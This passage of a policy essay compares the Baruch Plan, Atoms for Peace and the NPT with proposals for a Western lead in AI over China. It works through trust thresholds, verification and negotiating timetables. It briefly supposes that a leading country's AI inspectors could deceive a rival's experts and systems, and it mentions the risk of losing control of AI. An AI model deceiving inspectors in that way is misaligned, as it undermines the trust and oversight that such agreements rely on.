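Stalin took advantage of this by refusing to look afraid, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". The Carnegie Corporation of New York quotes Holloway as saying that its purpose was to break the monopoly and, in the meantime, deny the United States any political benefit from it. Stalin lost little by this policy, since nobody had told him what would happen if he refused to comply.

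Chinese leaders could be as stubborn as Stalin was, and if their spies are as deep inside American labs as *America's Superintelligence Project* concluded, they would also know when the Americans were bluffing. But Stalin was stubborn partly because he expected to have his own bomb within a few years. A Chinese government that didn't expect to catch up in AI that soon would have more reason either to settle or to fight.

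### The demand, the threat and the reason to believe it

The Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that "no clear strategy was devised for using the bomb to win concessions". The lack of a strategy may explain the results as well as any feature of the weapon does. To compel a rival, a government has to say what it wants, what it will do if refused, and why the rival should believe it. The American attempts lacked at least one of these, as do the strategies for a Western lead in AI.

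| Case | Demand | Threat | Reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1945 | More democratic governments in Romania and Bulgaria | None stated | None beyond the bombing of Japan |
| Berlin, 1948 | Unclear: open roads, or only no war | Atomic bombing, implied | Bombers that could not carry the bomb |
| Win first, then offer a deal | China gives up its superintelligence project | Defeat, implied | China sees that it is losing |
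| Entente, 2024 version | Adversaries stop competing with democracies | Isolation, backed by superior force | The coalition already withholds chips |

The entente's threat is the most believable, because the coalition only has to keep withholding chips and benefits to carry it out. But a country can live with isolation for a long time, as the Soviet Union did.

The rival also has to be able to accept the demand. In September 1945 Stimson considered asking the Soviet Union to respect individual liberty in return for a share in the bomb. He decided against it because he thought the Soviets would resent the demand so much that change would become less likely. Amodei's 2026 condition on AI-powered repression would require something similar of any autocracy that wants to join. A demand to close certain data centres and admit inspectors would be easier to accept and to check. The leader would still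 have to say what it would do if China refused, and convince China that complying would end the pressure.

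## How a rival reads the leader's offer, judged by the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, the only ones in the world, if every country let an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, who presented the offer, called it "the last, best hope of earth", but Soviet officials saw it as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The AI strategies also need a rival to accept terms that the leader finds generous, so it matters why the Soviet Union refused.

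In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI. They think the plan had so many reasons to fail that removing any one of them might have made no difference, which makes it hard to learn from.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Other people designed most of the Baruch Plan. In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy, and the committee passed the job to five consultants, who finished in March. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, led them, and Oppenheimer supplied the physics and much of the central idea.

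The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors visiting a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended to do later. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do research and generate power with fuel from the Authority. Any government caught running a dangerous plant of its own would be breaking the treaty, whatever it said the plant was for.

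The consultants also planned for failure by spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would be far ahead. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), one consultant imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" throwing out the Authority's staff and taking over a plant. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb, and in the meantime other countries would go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first. The plan therefore offered a warning rather than complete safety. It also relied partly on "denaturing" the Authority's fuel to make it useless for bombs, which the consultants wrongly believed was technically possible.

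Acheson's committee insisted that control come in stages. Vannevar Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its troops home and the Soviet Union had not, so giving up the bomb all at once would leave the Soviet army the strongest force in the world. The consultants disliked writing distrust of the Soviet Union into the plan, but they expected someone else to write the section on stages if they refused. They fixed only the first step, in which the Authority would survey the world's uranium and take control of it, and left most of the timetable to the negotiators. Acheson noted in the covering letter that nothing in the plan obliged the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began operating.

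### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, mainly because Congress trusted him. Baruch secured that trust by promising senators no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, which left him little room to compromise. He also refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' report and filled his delegation largely with bankers.

Baruch scaled back the Authority's ownership so that private companies could mine and refine uranium under its supervision. His most important addition was punishment for violations. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations. He thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for a long debate.

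Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also saw that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not change their minds. Guerreschi, who calls for a "Baruch Plan for AI" in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, probably gives the veto too much weight in blaming it for the failure of 1946.

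But the demand did political damage. The United States had insisted on a veto when the UN was founded because it would not let other countries order its troops into a war. A year later it asked the Soviet Union to give up the same protection. Baruch also stressed abolishing the veto so heavily to the American public that he could hardly back down.

Baruch kept the stages but made the last one harder to reach. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place.

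### Gromyko's counterproposal

Gromyko proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Countries would sign a treaty banning atomic bombs and destroy any they had within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. One committee would then arrange the exchange of scientific information, and another would work out how to ensure compliance.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
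|---|---|---|---|
| Opening step | Survey and control of uranium | Survey and control of uranium | Treaty banning the bomb |
| American bombs | Given up late, on a date to be negotiated | Given up once control and punishment work | Destroyed within three months |
| Mines | Owned by the Authority | Private ownership allowed, under the Authority's control | Not covered |
| Punishment | Not covered | Swift, with no veto | National laws, with the veto kept |

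In July Gromyko told a private committee meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought Gromyko's whole proposal "thoroughly disingenuous". He wrote in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946) that it was meant to win moral leadership and distract from inspection. Smith had a point, since under the proposal the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one.

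Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first, and the Soviet advantage was secrecy. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, which were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The Baruch Plan asked them to give up both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could look at the survey and then abandon the process, having given up very little.

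Secrecy about its uranium was also more valuable to the Soviet Union than Wallace could have known. American analysts went on underestimating Soviet uranium for years, and an honest survey in 1946 would have corrected them.

### Bikini and the vote

In July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested atomic bombs on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll. The tests had a lot to do with rivalry between the American armed services, but Wu thinks they might well have made the Soviets doubt the American promise to disarm. The tests broke no rule in the Baruch Plan, which let the United States keep making bombs until a late stage. That month Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

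The Soviet position appeared to soften in the autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his government that it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal from Molotov for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes these exchanges, which come from Stalin's papers.

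That October, though, the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government had no interest in the plan and wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control, according to the Department of Energy. The remark casts doubt on Stalin's public enthusiasm for inspection.

Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that three of America's friends, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, were also displeased with its rigidity, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. All five voted for the plan on 30 December, when the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Commission sent its report to the Security Council on 31 December, which is probably why some accounts date the vote to that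 day. The plan needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block. Talks continued at the UN until November 1949, almost three months after the first Soviet test.

### Why Stalin refused

The simplest explanation for the Soviet rejection of the plan is that Stalin wanted a bomb and was already building one. His crash programme was ten months old when Baruch presented the plan, and Soviet physicists started their graphite reactor five days before the vote on it. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up America's. If Gromyko was right, a better-drafted plan would not have won Soviet agreement.

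Inspection was a second obstacle, because foreign inspectors would have learned where the Soviet mines and plants were, and American bombers could then have attacked them. Openness might also have weakened a government that depended on secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a general problem for arms control, since monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can also endanger the other. They find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without Stalin seeing it as a threat to his survival.

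The Soviets also distrusted the UN, where most members sided with the United States. In December 1945 they had insisted that the new Commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. Skobeltsyn, who wanted his government to be more constructive, still expected any control body to be "in reality, probably… American". His fear was reasonable, since the Authority would have managed plants and controlled mines on Soviet soil. The vote of ten to none for the American plan can't have reassured the Soviets.

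Finally, the Soviets objected to the order of the stages. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. In February 1947 Gromyko complained that the plan put off the ban on atomic weapons "for an indefinite period of time", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947). The United States never said at which stage it would give up its bombs. Under the Commission's report, the Commission itself would decide when each stage was complete, and the United States had just won ten of its twelve votes.

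Negotiators could have changed the plan's stages and perhaps its voting rules. They could do much less about Stalin's bomb project or his need for secrecy, which were probably decisive. After talking to Sobolev, Baruch's aide concluded that the Soviets would not accept inspection even if the Americans stopped producing bombs. The best evidence against this view is a 1947 Soviet amendment proposing that the control body make some inspection decisions by majority vote. Wu thinks the Americans missed a chance to find out what the amendment meant. They might at least have learned whether the Soviets were bargaining.

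### Whether the American offer was sincere

The consultants seem to have meant what they wrote. Zaidi and Dafoe see every indication that the consultants thought their plan could work, and find it remarkable that influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up.

Baruch's motives are less clear. The historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Others point to his vanity, or to a wish to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated. His own officials were not eager to make concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets were doing the same, and also hoped to pick up information about the American programme.

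If the Soviets had accepted the Baruch Plan, Washington might have been in difficulty. Wu quotes an account of the talks by Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought American demobilisation had gone so far by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked". This might explain why the Americans were so vague about when they would disarm.

For Stalin, however, the sincerity of the offer mattered less than whether he could rely on it. He could not verify that Truman meant it, and even a sincere Truman could not bind Congress or the next president. Baruch told the UN that before a country gives up a winning weapon, it "must have more than words to reassure it". He was thinking of the United States, but the Soviet Union was also being asked to give up its chance of such a weapon, mostly in return for promises.

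### An illustration: how much trust an offer needs

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a leader offers a deal to a rival that is trying to catch up. Accepting is worth 60 to the rival if the leader keeps its word and 0 if it doesn't. Racing is worth 80 if the rival catches up and 20 if it fails.

Let *c* be the rival's estimate of its chance of catching up, and *t* its estimate of the chance that the leader keeps its word. Racing is worth 80*c* + 20(1 − *c*), or 20 + 60*c*. Accepting is worth 60*t*. The rival should therefore accept only if *t* exceeds *c* + 1/3.

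| Chance of catching up | Value of racing | Trust needed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62 | No promise is enough |
| 50% | 50 | 83% |
| 30% | 38 | 63% |
| 10% | 26 | 43% |

If the rival has a 70 percent chance of catching up, racing is worth 62 to it. It refuses the leader's offer, because even a promise it trusts completely is worth only 60. If the chance is 30 percent, racing is worth 38, and the rival accepts if it is at least 63 percent sure that the leader will keep its promise. A rival with no chance of catching up would still need to be 33 percent sure, because losing the race is better than disarming and being betrayed.

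Stalin was probably above the 70 percent line, since he had Fuchs's information and his officials had ordered the designers to have a bomb ready by January 1948. By these numbers he would have refused even if he had trusted Truman completely, so knowing whether the Americans were sincere would help us judge Truman and Baruch but would do little to explain why the plan failed.

The leader can also limit what the rival loses if the leader breaks its promise. Suppose the deal lets the rival keep enough of its own programme that a broken promise leaves it with 20 instead of 0. If the rival has a 30 percent chance of catching up, the trust it needs then falls from 63 percent to 45 percent. The consultants' idea of spreading atomic plants among many countries would have worked this way. But a rival that keeps part of its programme can also break the deal more easily, so the leader takes on some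 of the risk.

### Applying it to the AI offers

Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer once China's defeat is clear, when China's chance of catching up might be only 10 percent. To accept, China would then have to see at least a 43 percent chance that the leader would keep its promise. The lead that makes racing unattractive to China would also make this seemingly achievable level of trust harder to reach, because by his account the leader would be close to being able to disarm China.

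His terms are also harsher than Baruch's in one respect. The United States promised in 1946 to give up its bombs eventually, but under Aschenbrenner's plan it keeps its superintelligence project permanently while China gives up its own. China would presumably have to reveal its data centres, chip stocks and algorithms early so that its compliance could be checked. These are the equivalent of Wallace's two cards.

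Amodei's entente might earn the trust of smaller countries that join early, but China has less reason to trust it. If existing members judged whether a country had met the standards on repression, democracies would start with all the votes, and Skobeltsyn's complaint about an "American" control body would apply again.

China's view of its own prospects matters even more. Its models have recently been about seven months behind, and Amodei expects it to make its own advanced chips eventually. A Chinese planner could reasonably put the chance of catching up above two-thirds, and in the illustration no offer would be good enough at that point. Amodei would reduce that chance by withholding chips, but this can also reduce trust. If export controls cut China's estimate of its chance from 50 to 30 percent, the trust it needs to accept an offer falls from 83 to 63 percent. But if the controls also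 convince China that America wants to hold it back permanently, and its trust falls from 70 to 50 percent, it is still 13 points short.

### How China reads the controls and the coalition

Chinese officials have described American restrictions much as Molotov described the Baruch Plan in October 1946, when he called it a device for maintaining the American monopoly. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry described Amodei's call for a slowdown, which included tighter chip controls, as a bid for "technological hegemony". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, had already opposed exclusive groups based on ideology and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. Both objections apply to the entente that Amodei described a year later.

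In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Chinese scholars Yao Xu and Guo Borui read Amodei's June essay as a commercial and political document. They argue that compulsory safety tests would burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, which already runs such tests. They think the talk of a democratic coalition and tighter export controls is partly meant to repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. They also note that Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. They argue that a company concerned with the safety of all humanity would want the ban to apply everywhere.

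Yao and Guo are right that the domestic limit looks different from abroad. An American can read it as protection against tyranny, while a Chinese reader learns that the coalition would still be free to use such weapons on China. Their commercial argument is a weaker reason to reject the proposal, since a policy that suits Anthropic can still be wise.

Yao and Guo also report that on 12 June, a day after the date they give for Amodei's essay, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Yao and Guo use this to show that moving closer to the government can hurt a company. A country offered a share of AI's benefits through the entente might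 conclude that Washington can withdraw access overnight and that Amodei can't promise otherwise.

Public Chinese objections warrant as much caution as Soviet ones. In 1946 Stalin praised international control in public while his diplomat privately rejected the Baruch Plan. China may sincerely fear containment, or it may be objecting to gain chips and time. Its response to a specific proposal for inspecting data centres would be better evidence of its motives than another statement about hegemony.

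### China's proposals and the talks of 2026

China has made its own proposals. The 2023 initiative gives every country an equal right to develop AI and supports a role for the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Neither proposal explains how anyone would inspect another country's most advanced AI projects. Gromyko's plan had the same gap, and Americans can fairly ask why they should trust a Chinese promise they couldn't check.

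The two sides have partly exchanged positions since 1946, and in both periods each has preferred the forum where it had more support. The United States then favoured the UN, where it had a majority, and the Soviet Union relied on the veto. China now favours the UN, where developing countries hold most of the votes, while Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies.

The two governments have also negotiated directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent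 said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

The talks so far resemble those of December 1945 more than those of June 1946. In Moscow in 1945, the Soviets surprised Byrnes by readily agreeing to a UN commission on atomic energy. The serious disagreements began the following June, when both sides had to say who would give up what, and in which order. An incident channel avoids that problem because neither country has to reveal much or stop building anything. It could save lives in an emergency, but agreeing to one is weak evidence that either government would accept limits on its most advanced AI.

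### A shared fear of losing control

The most important difference between the bomb and AI may be that AI endangers its own makers. In 1946 each government feared the other's bombs, and having its own was an obvious protection. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Stalin did not seem very afraid of atomic weapons or an arms race. A country that fears losing control of AI does not protect itself from that danger by building it first.

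Suppose, in the same illustration, that a race carries a 30 percent risk that people lose control of AI, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. For a rival with a 70 percent chance of catching up, racing is then worth about 43 instead of 62. If accepting the deal removes the risk, the rival needs 72 percent trust in the leader's promise to accept, whereas before no level of trust was enough.

However, accepting removes the risk only if the leader also slows down. If China stops and the United States continues at the same speed, with the same 30 percent risk, accepting is worth at most 42 and China should still race. If the United States slows down enough to cut the risk to 10 percent, China should accept once its trust reaches about 80 percent. An offer based on a shared fear therefore has to limit the leader's project as well as the rival's. Aschenbrenner's pause of a few months for safety would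 partly do this, but China would need a way to verify it.

Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to verify than compliance with a nuclear one. Zaidi and Dafoe note that outsiders can detect nuclear tests and that the nuclear supply chain seems easier to control. AI is also already used throughout the economy, and private companies develop most of it. Its accident risks are harder to see as well, because Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, while the case that AI might escape control still rests largely on theory and much smaller incidents. Governments may not share this fear strongly enough, or at the same time, to change their decisions.

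Some differences favour an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, thought that today's great powers know more about one another than Truman and Stalin did and have less directly opposed interests. The United States and China also trade on a scale that the United States and the Soviet Union never did, so each has more to lose from a complete break. But AI has no obvious equivalent of the point at which a country has enough bombs to deter any attack, so both governments would find it harder to define a fair limit.

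## When the nonproliferation bargain was made, and with whom

Aschenbrenner's precedent for offering China a deal is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he describes in Situational Awareness as "ultimately underwritten by American military power". Nearly every country now belongs to the regime, so it is a more encouraging precedent than the Baruch Plan. But the United States built the regime with the Soviet Union, after losing the atomic monopoly.

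| Step | Date | Time since the first Soviet test | Soviet role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace speech | 8 December 1953 | 4 years 3 months | Invited to contribute |
| International Atomic Energy Agency begins work | 1957 | About 8 years | Co-founder |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 1 July 1968 | 18 years 10 months | Co-author |
| Treaty enters into force | 1970 | Over 20 years | Party, keeping its weapons |

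### Atoms for Peace and the Agency

Eisenhower did not claim to be bargaining from a decisive advantage. In his *"Atoms for Peace" Address* (1953), he told the United Nations that any American monopoly had "ceased to exist several years ago". He said that the United States still had far more weapons, but that even a vast superiority could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. Contributions would be small at first but would begin to shrink the stockpiles. The governments would not have to agree beforehand on worldwide inspection, which had divided the two sides in 1946.

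The bank, the part of the plan that required the Soviet Union to give something up, "never eventuated", according to *The Nuclear Power Bargain* in Issues in Science and Technology. The offer to other countries survived, so they could still get help with reactors if they promised to use it peacefully.

According to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, the United Nations unanimously approved the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, and the agency began work the next year. Its statute requires the agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age*, think the statute put much more weight on use than on control.

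In the 1950s both superpowers gave up secrecy and began sharing nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarises research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller. They then created the Agency together to place safeguards on such aid, meaning inspections and record-keeping that can reveal whether a country has diverted material to weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964.

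### A treaty drafted with Moscow

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made the bargain explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept the Agency's inspections, while countries that have them promise not to pass them on. All parties agree to cooperate on peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as the five nuclear powers and lets them keep their weapons in the meantime.

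The United States proposed a draft nonproliferation treaty on 17 August 1965 and the Soviet Union proposed another on 24 September, according to a 1968 document in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive. The main obstacle was an American plan for a Multilateral Force, which would have given West Germany a say in decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and most European governments opposed the plan. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) recounts that Washington could not move on a treaty until it decided to drop the plan.

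American and Soviet negotiators then worked out a text in private and presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967. In a note to other governments, the State Department wrote that the American co-chairman of the disarmament committee had "joined the Soviet Co-Chairman" in recommending it. The text had no agreed language on inspections. Moscow wanted the Agency to inspect the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, all of which belonged to NATO, but Euratom's members thought their own inspectors were enough. The superpowers had agreed on inspection language by January 1968. They revised the draft again under pressure from West Germany and non-aligned countries, and opened the treaty for signature on 1 July.

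This was a good bargain for the Soviet Union, which kept its arsenal and gained a barrier against a West German bomb, one of its main aims. The complaints came from countries that were asked to give something up. Italian officials spoke of "second-class status", Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and India refused to give up its nuclear option with China on its border. American and Soviet officials backed each other so often in later years that other governments accused them of "superpower collusion", according to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*.

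Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that collusion between the superpowers made the regime possible. In their theory, widespread nonproliferation requires the superpowers to coerce some states jointly, which is feasible only if most other states comply voluntarily because the bargain suits them. If this is right, the treaty is evidence that two rivals can work together to keep other states from getting a weapon when both want to. An AI treaty on the same model would let the United States and China keep their superintelligence projects while other countries gave up theirs.

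### India's reactor

Canada agreed in 1955 to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed in 1956 to supply the heavy water it needed. The reactor started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum. On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) points out that both suppliers had settled for weak safeguards.

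India had promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The United States had warned in 1970 that it did not consider such explosives peaceful, but India disagreed, and the two governments had never agreed on what the promise covered. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider 1974), a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, reviewed Indian officials' statements on nuclear policy and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here."

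Peaceful and military uses would be even harder to separate in an AI bargain than in the nuclear one. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, which Sophia Hatz co-wrote, notes that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but the same AI model may be able to design both a drug and a toxin.

Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment to India after the test, and the Soviet Union supplied replacements. Threatening to withdraw help gives a supplier little leverage if the customer can get that help elsewhere. India had never depended entirely on Washington. It had negotiated a reactor agreement with France in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*.

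### Whether peaceful aid spread the bomb

India may have been typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful help, even training for scientists, were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats.

Nicholas Miller reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Of the more than fifteen countries that have sought the bomb since the mid-1950s, only five already had a nuclear energy programme. Miller accepts that such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks they also make it politically harder, because they attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and leave the country dependent on suppliers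 that can cut off its fuel.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly about what to count. Fuhrmann counts all kinds of peaceful help, while Miller counts programmes meant to generate electricity, which take longer to build and are more expensive to lose. Miller's result is more hopeful for a country offering AI, but it applies only if recipients need continuing supplies. A country that rents access to a model on American servers can lose it overnight, whereas one that has received the model itself is in a position closer to India's with its reactor.

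### How much the American lead contributed

American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as fifteen countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. Since the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature, only Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have joined the five recognised nuclear powers, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. Scholars disagree about how much the treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Etel Solingen credits the nonproliferation regime with some successes but thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more.

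The best evidence for Aschenbrenner comes from studies of American pressure. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the United States used its military, economic and civilian nuclear power to change the incentives of countries considering a bomb. Miller thinks an important reason why Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons is the threat of American sanctions on their energy programmes. So Aschenbrenner is right that American power helped sustain the regime.

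But these countries were not America's main rival, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection. Much of America's leverage also came from selling reactors and fuel, and it weakened as other sellers appeared. Nephew and Bowen note that Russia and China often offer better financing, and that only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan have accepted the strictest American terms, which forbid making the most sensitive nuclear materials at home.

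Bell and colleagues also mention Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory after the Cold War. This is closer to what Aschenbrenner wants from China, since these countries surrendered something they had. But Ukraine's experience is a poor argument for such a deal, because Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders, then invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

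### The timetable

Even a leader with a willing partner needs time to negotiate. The atomic monopoly lasted 1,505 days, counting from the Trinity test. Baruch presented his plan on day 333, and the UN commission voted on it 199 days later, on day 532. On the same schedule, a leader in AI with a two-year lead would have 198 days left after the vote.

A well-prepared government could save most of the first 333 days by drafting its offer in advance, but the negotiations are harder to shorten. The Americans had some warning too. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, scientists and officials began in 1944 to consider how to control atomic energy.

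| Negotiation | Days | Share of a two-year lead | Multiple of a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, from presentation to vote | 199 | 27% | 3.3 |
| NPT, from identical drafts to signing | 312 | 43% | 5.1 |
| Atoms for Peace, from speech to approval of the Agency | About 1,040 | About 142% | About 17 |
| NPT, from first American draft to signing | 1,049 | 144% | 17 |

The Baruch talks were the quickest of the four, and they failed. The NPT took almost three years from the first draft, although the superpowers agreed on its purpose and neither had to give up any weapons. Agreements that limited the superpowers' own arsenals could take longer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed AI treaty, notes that the START agreement of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent talks.

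A two-year lead would therefore leave time for a short negotiation, unless the leader used much of it for safety work. A two-month lead would be too short even for negotiations that moved as fast as those of 1946.

### Whether AI could speed up diplomacy

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. AI might help speed them up. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests software that negotiates for each side while keeping that side's information confidential. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI intermediaries that examine secret material to check compliance but cannot pass it on. Stalin refused inspection partly because it could have shown American bombers where to find his plants, and such an intermediary would have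 removed that reason.

*Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2026), proposes a much faster timetable. Once AI passed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and host an international convention, where delegates could use AI to help them deliberate. By comparison, more than six months passed between Baruch's speech and the vote.

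In 1946, however, the main problem was deadlock rather than slow drafting. Gromyko replied within five days, and then neither side would move. Suppose half of the 199 days had gone on drafting and analysis and half on waiting for governments to decide. AI that made the first half ten times faster would cut the total to about 110 days, still nearly twice a two-month lead.

Verification also depends on physical work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence) and could begin with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined cheat. The other three use security features in chips or separate devices attached to them, which cheats could probably get around until engineers have done much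 more research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges an early start because some methods "require serial time", meaning steps that must be done one after another. AI could speed up the research, but people would still have to make the devices, install them in both countries and satisfy each government that the other had not tampered with them.

Both sides would also have to be able to trust the AI inspectors. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the leader's AI is far better than China's when the offer comes, so Chinese officials could reasonably fear that it would deceive their own experts and systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AI could let countries make binding commitments. That would solve a large part of Aschenbrenner's problem, but only if the weaker side could confirm that the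 commitments were binding.

Cheaper monitoring might help more with keeping an agreement than with reaching one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a rival six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can advance and the less time the other has to respond. A cheating rival would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. With Gan's illustrative numbers, both countries can gain from keeping the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Both periods are shorter than the roughly 34 months it took to negotiate the NPT, so a temporary pause would run out before negotiators working at that pace had finished a permanent treaty.

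The best use of AI may be to prepare before anyone has a decisive lead. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments begin by exchanging information, such as the locations of large data centres. Neither side would have to win first, and inspectors could build on the information exchanged.

### What the AI strategies can borrow

The nuclear record supports offering third countries useful technology in exchange for giving up a dangerous capability. It is a precedent for the benefits that Amodei's entente offers new members, as long as the offer also takes account of India. The supplier has to define peaceful use before delivering anything, keep control of something the recipient continues to need, and get other suppliers to insist on similar terms.

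China is one of those other suppliers. Its companies already release open-weight models, so a country that disliked the entente's conditions could turn to China, much as India turned to the Soviet Union. The nonproliferation bargain held as well as it did because the two largest suppliers usually wanted the same result. A coalition that tried to copy the bargain while isolating China would lack the cooperation between the main suppliers that helped it work.

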